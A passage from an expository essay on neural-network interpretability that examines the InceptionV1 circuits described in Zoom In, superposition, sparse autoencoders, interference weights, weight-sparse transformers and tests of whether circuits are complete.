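One head facing either way gives 1, but equal evidence for both directions gives 0. This resembles XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. The real circuit's inhibition may be less complete than in the example.

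Olah and colleagues also concede that some parts of heads influence the later detectors directly, bypassing the two pathways. They do not report how much of the final response depends on the pathways. The left-right circuit seen in the weights could therefore be real but account for only a modest share of that response.

*Zoom In* promised a later article that would test the circuit by editing its weights, but no such article seems to have appeared. The closest test is the edit from Olah's 2020 talk, after which the network misclassified animals facing right because it had lost its right-facing head-and-neck detector. His slides give no numbers for the edit, such as accuracy before and after or how many photographs were tested, and no result for animals facing left. Anyone with the network could get these results by testing each photograph alongside its mirror image.

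Even with those numbers, deleting a neuron would mostly test what it detects, and much less how it connects to others. Setting only the inhibitory weights between the pathways to zero would test the connections more directly. If the proposed wiring is right, the union neuron should then respond more to pictures that contain heads facing both ways. In the invented example, its input would rise from 0 to 2 for such pictures and stay at 1 for a single head. This edit could show that the wiring is wrong even if every neuron is labeled correctly.

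### A car feature stored among dog neurons

Layer mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network, has a neuron that detects cars. Its weights are as easy to read as those of a curve detector. Window detectors excite it from the top of its input patch and wheel detectors from the bottom, because cars in photographs usually have their windows above their wheels.

The next layer has no car neuron like the one in 4c, though it could have copied it. The network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This is called superposition, and it produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization of this neuron shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, with no common theme.

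Olah and colleagues think superposition lets the network represent more features than it has neurons. For example, three neurons can represent four features, three dog parts and a car, if each neuron detects a different dog part, only one part is visible in any picture, and a car activates all three neurons at 1. A later neuron can detect the car by adding the three activations and subtracting 2, which gives 1 for a car and less than zero for a dog part. Another can detect the first dog part by subtracting the second and third activations from the first, which gives 1 for that part and −1 for a car.

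The scheme fails when a car and the first dog part appear together. The activations are then 2, 1 and 1, so the calculation for the dog part gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the dog part goes undetected. Olah and colleagues therefore add the condition that cars and dogs should not occur together. The scheme works far better with many neurons. If each feature is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron, n neurons allow only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

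The car circuit is evidence against one rival explanation, that detecting cars and detecting dogs are too entangled for the network to separate, because the network had already separated them in 4c. But this doesn't show that it mixed them again to save neurons. *Zoom In* offers that reason as a belief and reports no experiment to test it.

### Twenty-five connections in one weight

Superposition is a serious problem for reading weights neuron by neuron. Suppose an earlier neuron responds to both wheels and snouts, and a later one to both cars and dogs. A large positive weight between them sensibly makes wheels count as evidence for cars and snouts as evidence for dogs, but it also makes wheels count for dogs and snouts for cars. The network stores one number for all four connections, so weights from other neurons have to cancel the two unwanted ones. Someone who looks only at this pair can't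 tell which of the four the network relies on. Olah and colleagues give a larger case in which each neuron has five meanings, so the one weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

This doesn't refute the circuits claim as *Zoom In* words it, because the essay allows a feature to be a combination of neurons and gives a formula for the weight between two such combinations. But using the formula requires already knowing the combinations. The published readings of curves, texture changes and dog heads rely mostly on neurons that each have one clear meaning, so these circuits are probably easier to read than the network as a whole. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge to their program, and hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

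In his talk, Olah also asked whether a network might contain "hidden features" that nobody sees because each is only a small part of many neurons. Even careful study of individual neurons would miss these features. Sparse autoencoders search for combinations of neurons instead, and Gorton (2024) used them to find that at least some of the InceptionV1 neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

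## How complete the circuits are

The published circuits could be incomplete in several ways. They might cover only a small part of InceptionV1. The circuit for a given neuron might leave out much of that neuron's input. And neurons might be the wrong units to analyze, in which case even a full account of every neuron would miss some features.

### The share of neurons understood

In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, the team would have understood about 850 neurons there and about 2,150 of the roughly 9,000 in later layers, or 24%. This is a large gap, because the later layers are where the network distinguishes dog breeds.

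These figures count neurons, not circuits, and Olah gave no count for the weights between neurons. His slides also give no criterion for "quite well". He wrote, "Presently, no human being understands any non-trivial neural network", and proposed fully understanding one as a challenge for the field. He suggested InceptionV1 as the network and asked how anyone would define success.

### The weights that the curve circuit leaves out

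Olah and colleagues describe lines and early curves as the "primary story" behind the curve detectors but acknowledge "a long tail of smaller connections to other features". The tail could be very long, since 6,400 expanded weights (256 maps of 25 weights each) lead from layer 3a into a single detector.

Whether these small weights matter depends on how their effects add up. Suppose 6,000 of them each add or subtract 0.01 for a given image. If the signs are effectively random, the total will typically be around 0.01 × √6000, or about 0.8, which adds a little noise to a curve detector. If they all add 0.01 for some kind of image, the total is 60, and the neuron also responds to something that nobody would find by reading the large weights.

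One way to look for another trigger is to check which images make a neuron fire, as one of the Circuits researchers did for neuron 379 of layer 3b (3b:379). He hand-labeled more than 800 images, sampled evenly across the range of activations, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. He sorted them into four groups: curves, imperfect curves (for example, too flat or slightly off-angle), curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve.

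When the neuron fired strongly, the image usually contained a suitable curve. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly, so the researchers also weighted each activation level by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. Let p(a) be the frequency of activation a, and q(a) the fraction of images at that level labeled as curves or imperfect curves. The share of the neuron's expected activation that comes from curves is then

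$$\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da}$$

This came to 55%. The researchers attributed the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They had some evidence for this. When they visualized which neurons in 3a drove the response, many images that had seemed to contain no curve turned out to contain a subtle one. The labeler had also struggled with faint curves because he began to see afterimages after hundreds of images.

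A skeptic could reply that the visualizations may make an unrelated image look more curved than it is, because they show the response in terms of the features in 3a, many of which are lines and curves. The study also covers only one neuron and one labeler, who knew the hypothesis. On the other hand, given the circuit, we should expect some weak responses to straight lines and off-angle curves, and a skeptic who suspects a second function should be able to say what it is. The true share is probably above 55%, but this study can't show how far above. Several new labelers who had never seen the visualizations could give a better estimate.

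### From neurons to learned features

Even a neuron with a clear meaning may be only part of a feature. Gorton tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the Circuits researchers had studied. The training penalized activity so that only a few features would be active at once. Gorton allowed two to eight features per neuron, depending on the layer.

Some of the learned features in 3b closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations those neurons did not cover. Gorton showed this with the drawn-curve test that the Circuits researchers had used on the neurons.

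Neuron 359 of 3b, a double-curve detector, split mainly into three features. Two of these detected one curve each, but the third was still a double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two separate features, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

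For layer 3b, Gorton first trained an autoencoder only on the branch that uses 5×5 weight maps, assuming that each feature would sit within one branch. A later autoencoder for the whole layer showed that features often span branches. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Many others were spread widely. Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

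*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* examines branch specialization in layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that cover whole layers and keep only the 32 most active features at each position. In mixed4d, color features are concentrated in a 1×1 branch, while animal-part features typically have 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch. The study also traces a small circuit, much like the dog-head circuit, in which features for animals facing left and right feed an animal-face feature in the next layer. It doesn't measure how much of the face feature's input comes from these features.

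The original account of the curve circuit still holds. The known detectors reappear among the learned features, and nothing in Gorton's results contradicts the explanation of how lines and early curves build them. But the account left out several curve detectors and the neurons in other branches that help represent the same features. Gorton tested what the new curve detectors respond to and did not trace the weights behind them. They are probably built like the others, but this has not been checked.

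Neurons may still be adequate units for some purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. But a circuit can involve few neurons without each having a single meaning, so naming them is still a problem.

### Interference weights

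Even with the right features, not all the weights between them would be meaningful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when a network represents many features with fewer neurons, it also compresses the connections between those features. This creates interference weights, which connect features for no useful purpose.

A small example shows where they come from. Suppose a network should pass three features on unchanged, but has only two channels to carry them. It can represent the features as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the columns of W are these directions, the weights from the three features to their three copies are

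$$W^{T}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s on the diagonal of the matrix carry each feature to its own output. The six values of −0.5 connect unrelated features. When only the first feature is active, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two errors to zero. When the first two features are active together, each comes out at 0.5, half its correct value. This does little harm if the features rarely occur together, but someone reading the matrix might conclude from the negative weights that the features are competing alternatives.

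Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two such networks, each with 100 features and 20 channels, from different random starting points. The useful weights matched across the two networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic version of the experiment, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds.

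Turner and colleagues also measured how much of their one-layer text model consists of useless connections like the one from "IN" to "utions". They multiplied out the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between words, positions and learned features. They then ranked these weights by their estimated effect on the model's predictions and deleted them, starting with the lowest-ranked. Deleting 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1% on a typical prediction. Deleting 85% lowered that probability by about 7%.

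That leaves tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights improved predictions on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a network's circuits, and suspect that a better choice of features would help more. If InceptionV1 is similar, much of the long tail behind a curve detector is unnecessary but harmless, and some of it is useful.

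### Explaining one prompt or every input

Researchers can avoid much of this clutter by explaining one input at a time. On a given input, a connection contributes the earlier feature's activation times the weight, which is zero if that feature is inactive, however large the weight. An attribution graph shows the contributions that led to a language model's output on one prompt, so most interference weights never appear in it. Olah, Turner and Conerly say this was the main reason their team studied such graphs.

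A weight applies to every input, but a graph built for one prompt may miss connections that matter for another. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the language model GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier studied this task across many prompts and found neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely.

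Goodfire then tested the features from its graph on other starting years. One contributed only for years from 1706 to 1714, and another only for 1711. These features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general rule for comparing numbers. Goodfire suggests that pooling several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The comparison with the earlier work isn't exact, because that work studied neurons rather than learned features.

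### Training networks to have readable weights

Another approach is to train a network that has few connections in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

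They then took 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do each one. On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

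A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the kind of test that *Zoom In* called for, since a wrong reading of the circuit would probably have led to a wrong prediction.

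Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The team also chose the circuits it read in detail because they looked simple.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights in such models have a short description. A language model proposed rules for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is import or from". A rule passed if the weight kept at least 75% of its effect when switched on only where the rule applied, and at most 25% when switched on only elsewhere.

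The researchers then checked the rules repeatedly on new text. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed. The share was 9.6% in a second sparse model and 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture. The true shares may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby words and not to meaning. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Sparse training therefore makes weights much easier to describe, but most of them are still not understood.

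### Decomposing the weights of an existing network

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and splits its weights into simpler pieces. In one version, each weight matrix becomes a sum of components:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each component reads from one direction in the earlier layer and writes to one direction in the later layer. The components must add up to the original weights, and training favors decompositions in which only a few components matter for any given input. To check which ones matter, the method removes random subsets of the others and measures whether the output changes. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* argues that such methods can work on any architecture, including attention layers, where activation-based methods have had difficulty.

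Olah, Turner and Conerly raise a possible problem with the sum. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them as opposite directions along a single channel. One weight of 2 doubles both, but adding up a separate weight of 2 for each feature would wrongly give 4. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but they think this becomes less natural when features share their weights only partly.

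### Testing whether a circuit is complete

A quantitative test of completeness removes everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the behavior is left. If M is the network's score on a task, M_C the score with only the circuit intact, and M₀ the score with the circuit removed as well, the circuit accounts for this fraction of the performance:

$$\frac{M_C-M_0}{M-M_0}$$

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways. They froze every unit outside a circuit at its average activation, and the model could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit's few units, performance fell sharply, as expected if the model relies on the circuit.

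Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search with so many units to choose from can find a combination of removals that produces almost any simple behavior. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

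Drori also searched for circuits that choose between "him" and "her" in sentences about two people of opposite genders. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. The circuits probably picked the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. Drori blames the search procedure, not sparse training. One commenter recommended removing random subsets of the units outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to make it fail, so that a false circuit is less likely to pass the test.

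The InceptionV1 circuits are less exposed to this problem, because people read them from the weights instead of searching for the circuit that scored best. But *Zoom In* reports no completeness score for any of them. Olah ran a reverse test by deleting the right-facing head detector, but gave no numbers. The closest result for an image model comes from the vision transformer, but it concerned circuits for whole classes rather than for curves.

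A good test of the curve circuit would replace the input through the unexplained weights with its average over many photographs. The researchers could then compare the ten neurons' responses to new photographs before and after the replacement, and check how much accuracy the whole network loses. Setting those weights to zero would be less fair, because thousands of small weights could together supply a steady offset, and removing it would shift a neuron's firing threshold.

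Some philosophers would say that an explanation need not pass such a test in full. The strict standard requires an explanation of a mechanism to include every causally relevant part. Rabiza replies that explanations of neural networks can be "mechanism sketches", which leave out some details on purpose. He mainly means physical details, such as which hardware runs the network. The small weights are part of the computation itself, so this argument doesn't obviously excuse leaving them out. But Rabiza also accepts that a useful explanation may leave some operations of individual neurons obscure. That seems reasonable for the curve detectors if removing the unexplained weights barely changes their responses to photographs, but much less so if the responses change a lot.
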